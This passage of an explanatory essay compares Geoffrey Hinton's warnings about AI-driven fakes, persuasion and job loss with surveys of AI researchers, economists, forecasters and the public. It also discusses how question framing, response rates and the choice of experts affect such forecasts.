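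For its Future of Jobs Report of January 2025, the World Economic Forum also asked more than 1,000 companies with over 14 million workers what they expected by 2030. About 40% expected to cut staff where AI could automate tasks. The Forum estimated that 92 million jobs worldwide would disappear and 170 million would be created, but those figures also include the effects of ageing populations, the shift to green energy and slower growth. Employers know their own plans better than academics do, but few know what their competitors will do or what AI will be able to do in 2030.

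### Economists and forecasters

Economists have answered more precise questions. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from 69 academic economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy research, 38 superforecasters (people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting events) and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

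The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in labour force participation, about what an ageing population would cause anyway. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, can reveal harm that the unemployment rate misses, because people who give up looking no longer count as unemployed. One percentage point of participation is about 2.7 million Americans. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in the usual medium-term forecasts, so these groups expected AI to make the country richer without putting many people out of work.

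Karger and colleagues also asked people to suppose that AI would progress rapidly and surpass humans at many mental and physical tasks. On that assumption, the experts forecast substantial economic changes. These forecasts are the more relevant comparison for Hinton, because he more or less takes it for granted that AI will do nearly all routine mental work. His disagreement with the median economist may therefore be smaller than it looks. It is partly about how quickly AI will improve, which is his own subject, and partly about what the effects would be.

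According to an article that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, economists see little evidence so far that AI is disrupting the job market, but they are starting to take the possibility seriously and worry that governments are not ready for it.

Short-range forecasts are even less alarming. In mid-2026, economists and labour market analysts on a panel for the Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, on average expected unemployment of 4.37% in December 2026 and 4.38% in June 2027. The most pessimistic quarter of the panel expected about 4.7%. The polling firm Pulsenomics, which runs the panel, says it has more than 100 members. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so even the average forecast looks slightly too pessimistic, though the rate was low partly because people had stopped looking for work.

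Longer-range forecasts are less reassuring. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a record, lists median forecasts for American employment of a 1% rise by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035. The 2035 figure would mean about 6.4 million fewer jobs. If everyone affected kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4% to nearly 8%, which the United States has usually reached only in severe recessions. In practice many would retire or stop looking, and some of the fall could come from ageing or low immigration. One contributor to the site expects slow adoption to delay the effects and is "extremely" uncertain about the period five to ten years ahead.

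Metaculus forecasters thus expect an outcome closer to Hinton's warning than the economists do, though they put it about a decade away and think it might be no worse than a bad recession.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not choose between these forecasts. It traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. Hinton's case for mass unemployment depends on particular answers to both questions. He counts both fakes and job loss as misuse, whereas the report lists fakes and manipulation under malicious use and labour-market effects under systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI.

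### Changing the question changes the answer

The most striking framing effect appears in the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

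| Possible with a probability of | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50%, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people thinking about occupations may have pictured physical work, or employers actually replacing staff, despite the instructions. Respondents who got the occupation question had also just considered specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job probably makes automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

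They most often named computer and mathematical work among the last jobs to be automated, with 91 suggestions, ahead of health practitioners with 56. That prediction has held up poorly, because software is the field where AI has since improved most visibly.

The researchers' answers also depended on the form of the question. Those who gave a year for each of three probabilities reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 17 years, or about 2040. Those who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. In Stockholm, Hinton gave AI smarter than people an even chance of arriving between 2029 and 2044. His forecast is typical of the first group's but at least 13 years earlier than the second's. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

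Confusion can also arise after people have answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists who answer new questions every month. The panel is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on the economists' study. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI could, for example, outcompete any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of slow progress.

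A reader objected that the institute had asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was sure that progress would fall somewhere between moderate and rapid, and who expected 40% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 40% without believing that the events in the rapid scenario had a 40% chance of happening. The institute later changed the wording in its report.

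A 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower numbers. Forecasts of mass unemployment could vary in the same way. Someone who first reads that American unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression will probably give a different number from someone who first reads that it is now 4%.

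### Who answers

AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the people replied. Pew's response rate among experts was 12%. Those rates are normal for surveys of specialists, but the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

If 15% of a group answer a survey and 86% of them are highly concerned, those respondents make up 12.9% of the whole group. For the highly concerned to be a minority of the group, fewer than 44% of the people who didn't reply would have to share that concern. That would be a big difference from the 86% among respondents, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a majority are highly concerned about fakes. The exact figure is less certain, because if 60% of the non-respondents were highly concerned, the true figure would be about 64%.

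Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part and described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would not be especially likely to respond. They then compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. Women were 66% as likely to reply as the average, and people working in industry were 61% as likely. The researchers found no sign that such differences would change the results much.

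The comparison could cover only traits visible from outside, such as gender or employer, and not how much a person had thought about AI's effects on society. That matters because 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. If people who think a lot about this subject are more likely to answer questionnaires on it, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Cause and effect between thinking and worry could run in either direction, though, since worried people probably read more about what worries them.

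The answers also depend on who counts as an expert. AI Impacts wrote to researchers around the world who had published technical papers. Pew's list of 21 conferences included academic meetings and trade shows such as the AI Summit New York, where people often sell AI for a living. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers to match the profession because nobody knows its make-up. For its surveys of the public, Pew starts from random samples of home addresses and weights the answers by age, education and other traits. Although only 3% of the people Pew originally approached ended up answering, these surveys are better evidence of what Americans think than the expert survey is of what experts think.

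### How well panels have done

Forecasting panels are useful because their answers can be checked and found wrong. They are commonly scored with the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A prediction of "massive unemployment" can't be scored this way because, without a date by which it should happen, there is no point at which *o* can be set to 0.

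Forecasts about AI have a mixed record so far. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of problems soon after the survey closed. The experts had probably underestimated the pace of AI progress by several years, though a later score could be lower because the problems change over time.

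According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in a separate survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. But they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

This gives some support to Hinton's tendency to expect fast progress, and a reason for caution about the conclusions he draws from it. AI may advance faster than the economists' median forecast assumes. But forecasts of how society would react were also wrong, some too high and others too low, so faster progress in AI doesn't by itself mean that jobs will disappear sooner.

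### Hinton compared with the others

The table lists Hinton's claims beside the closest answers from each group. "AI researchers" covers the AI Impacts respondents and Pew's experts, and "forecasters" means Metaculus.

| | Hinton | AI researchers | Economists | Forecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fakes** | Already corrupting elections in 2024; people lose track of what is true | 86% see substantial or extreme concern over 30 years; 61% expect harm to elections within 20 years | No comparable question | No comparable question | 78% highly concerned about impersonation; 50% expect harm to elections within 20 years |
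| **Persuasion** | Possible now; messages fitted to personal data would be very convincing | 79% see substantial or extreme concern about manipulated public opinion over 30 years | No comparable question | No comparable question | No comparable question |
| **Job loss** | Beginning by 2025; "massive", with no number or end date | 39% expect fewer jobs within 20 years; 25% highly concerned | Small fall in participation by 2030; unemployment about 4.4% in mid-2027 | Employment down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035 | 71% expect fewer jobs within 20 years |

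Hinton takes the danger of fakes about as seriously as most AI researchers do, but he stands out for the timing. Surveys asked about the next 20 or 30 years, while he described the corruption of elections as already under way, which the evidence from the 2024 elections didn't show. None of these surveys asked about what may be the most important part of his warning, that people will stop believing true recordings.

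Most AI researchers share Hinton's general worry about manipulation. He also claims, more specifically, that personal data would make messages more convincing. No survey asked about this, and the studies reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have conflicting results.

Hinton's view on jobs is at the severe end of the range in every expert group. The median economist expects little effect by 2030, and Metaculus forecasters expect a serious but limited one by 2035. Even among AI experts, only a minority expect fewer jobs. The American public comes closest to his view, since most now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but this doesn't show how large a loss they expect.

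His forecast of when AI will become smarter than people is much less unusual. If AI researchers mostly share his timetable but not his view of employment, they disagree with him about what employers and customers will do with AI. Economists know more about that question, but the largest comparison of their views with those of AI experts included only 69 economists, and their median answer assumed slower AI progress than he expects.
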